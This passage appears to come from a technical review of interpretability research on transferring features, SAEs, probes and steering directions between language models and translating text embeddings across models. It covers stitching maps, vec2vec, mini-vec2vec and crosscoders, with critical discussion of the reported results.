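| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' predictions as close to the originals'. But the percentages make the damage look small because the loss is logarithmic. In the worst case, moving from the small Gemma model to the large one raised the loss by 0.92, which multiplies the perplexity by about 2.5. No stitched model did better than the small model alone. The affine map carries over much of the information, since an unrelated activation would make the predictions far worse, but the models do not arrange their information in the same way.

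Mapping an activation from the small model to the large one and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1%. This shows that the mapping preserves the information, but not that the large model can use it, because the map could store it in directions that the large model ignores. Mapping from the large model to the small one and back raised the loss by between 1.4% and 13%.

The same maps can move an entire SAE from a small model to a large one. One map takes the large model's activation down to the small model's space, the SAE encodes and decodes it, and another map takes the result back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into one new SAE with its own encoder and decoder. Moving an SAE from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B raised the unexplained share of the variance from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the moved features span no more dimensions than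 the small model has. For example, features from Pythia-70M can cover at most 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M.

A transferred SAE is still a useful starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, SAEs that started this way reached an explained variance of about 90% with 30 to 50% less computation than SAEs that started from random weights. This comparison includes the computation for training the maps but assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. For small dictionaries, training the maps took more computation than it saved. The transferred features also changed direction less during training than features that started at random. Later agreement between the two models' dictionaries is therefore weak evidence of convergence, just as a shared seed can make two SAEs look more alike.

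Probes transferred well between models. Averaged over eight tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M's activations was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering is a stricter test, because the second model has to respond to the transferred direction. Chen and colleagues took directions that make a Gemma model answer in a particular language instead of English and transferred them between the 2B and 9B models. The transferred directions worked on average, but for some languages they worked about as well as directions found in the target model itself, and for others they had almost no effect. They tended to work better for more common languages. Transferring directions for other instructions, such as the format of an answer, gave weaker results.

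Individual features also transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their content, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. They then checked whether each feature made similar contributions to next-token predictions before and after being transferred between two GPT-2 models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. The larger model may use its additional dimensions for more specific meanings, which would leave some of the smaller model's broad features without a close match. The test didn't involve changing the features, so it shows a correlation, not a shared function.

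There is some direct evidence that a feature can keep its role when moved between networks. One feature in GPT-2 small increases a later attention head's attention to the start of the text, which in effect switches the head off. After the feature was moved to GPT-2 medium, removing its contribution again reduced a head's attention to the start, so it had kept this role. But in GPT-2 medium it also had the opposite effect on attention elsewhere, which Chen and colleagues could not explain. A moved feature can thus gain a new role while keeping its old one, so someone who checked only for the old role would call the transfer a success and could miss side effects.

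### Matching without paired data

Stitching requires both networks to process the same texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement for text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. Its method, vec2vec, learns from two sets of a million embeddings each, which come from different embedding models and have no texts in common.

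The method sends both sets of embeddings through a shared space and trains the translation to meet several goals. A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to do so. An embedding translated into the other space and back should return to where it started. Translation should also preserve the similarities between embeddings, which supplies the information that a set of pairs would normally provide. When Jha and colleagues removed this last goal, accuracy between two of the models fell from 91% to zero.

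For each test, they translated an embedding and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the embedding of the same text. One baseline applied no translation. The other used optimal transport, a family of methods that match two sets of points at the lowest total cost. It had an advantage because both sets contained the same texts.

When two embedding models were built from the same base network, the baseline with no translation already identified the right text at least 99% of the time, so vec2vec's success on those pairs is not evidence of convergence. Pairs with different base networks are more informative, because both baselines scored about 0% on them while vec2vec scored between 82% and 100%. Matching accuracy is a better test than average similarity, which can be high simply because all the embeddings in a space point in roughly the same direction. In one case, optimal transport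 produced embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones, almost the same as vec2vec's 0.87, but it almost never identified the right text.

The translated embeddings also supported some of the same inferences as the originals. Between models with different base networks, the closest of 19 topic labels was correct for 24 to 37% of translated tweets, about as often as for the original embeddings. For medical records, a correct disease was among the ten closest descriptions for only 9 to 36% of translated records, compared with at least 76% for the originals. Even partial success is a privacy risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could learn about the documents without access to the model that produced them.

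The method has limits. On medical records, it identified the right record between 1% and 60% of the time when the models had different base networks. Translation to or from CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, was right between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unreliable. With a fixed training budget, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for related models, but only 3 of 15 for unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues therefore trained several times and reported the best run. They regard their results as compelling evidence for a strong version of the Platonic hypothesis for text. The evidence is good for embeddings of ordinary prose, but the CLIP results give little support for extending the hypothesis to other kinds of data.

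Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, showed that a far simpler method is enough for five of these models. It first runs k-means separately on each set of embeddings, usually with 20 clusters. It then matches the cluster centres by trying to find the ordering π that maximises

Σ Sᵢⱼ Tπ(i)π(j)

Here Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between centres i and j in the first space, and T holds the similarities in the second. A correct match pairs centres that have the same relations to all the others. If the centres formed a perfect square, eight orderings would match equally well, but the clusters of real texts are irregular enough to break the symmetry, much as the point at (2, 1) did.

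There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 clusters, so the search is only approximate, and k-means can return different clusters on each run. Dar deals with both problems by repeating the clustering and matching 30 times and combining the results. The method then describes each embedding by its similarity to the matched centres and pairs it with the average of the 50 embeddings in the other set that have the most similar descriptions. It calculates the best rotation from these rough pairs and refines it repeatedly.

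The method was right 96 to 100% of the time, matching or beating vec2vec for almost every pair of models. It used 60,000 texts, compared with vec2vec's 2 million, and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. One pair needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and when the method failed on this pair, it was still about 90% accurate.

Dar's clusters show that unsupervised features can support transfer without being good concepts. The clusters are unstable, and nobody needs to know what they stand for. They only have to divide both sets of texts roughly the same way often enough for the errors to cancel out. This probably requires both sets to contain similar texts, as they did here. If one set contained only medical records and the other only tweets, the clusters would differ even if the two networks were identical.

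Identifying the right text is also easier than reproducing its embedding. After subtracting each space's average embedding, Dar found cosine similarities of only 0.49 to 0.71 between the translated embeddings and the correct ones, or angles of roughly 45 to 60 degrees. This was close enough to pick the right text from 8,192 because the wrong ones were further away. The same error could matter much more when the aim is to find a single feature's precise direction and change that feature without affecting anything else.

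### Dictionaries trained on several networks

Instead of matching two finished dictionaries, researchers can train one dictionary on both networks. Chen and colleagues mention one such design, the crosscoder, as a variant of the SAE that researchers use to compare models. In simplified form, it gives both networks the same text and computes a single sparse code from the two activations, x₁ and x₂:

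z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + a)

x̂₁ = D₁z + b₁

x̂₂ = D₂z + b₂

Each feature has one strength but two directions, one in each network. The shared text determines which activations go together, so no separate map between the networks is needed. If a feature's direction in one network has almost zero length, the feature seems to belong only to the other network.

The training penalty can distort that comparison. Training commonly penalises each feature's strength multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Suppose both networks represent a property, with size 10 in the first and size 1 in the second. If the feature's strength is 1, a penalty with weight λ shortens both directions by λ/2, just as it weakens the active features of an ordinary SAE. Once λ reaches 2, the second direction has zero length, and the property wrongly appears exclusive to the first network. A TopK design avoids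 this particular error.

A shared dictionary can also make two properties look like one. Suppose the first network detects French text and the second detects only accented letters. The two properties usually occur together, so a single shared feature can reconstruct most of both activations, and sparsity favours it over two separate features. An English sentence containing "café" would reveal the difference, but such sentences may be too rare to affect training. A label based on the feature's strongest examples would probably be "French" for both networks.

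Training the two halves together also partly builds in their agreement, and another seed could divide the shared features differently. A better test is to change a shared feature in both networks and see whether their answers change in the same way.
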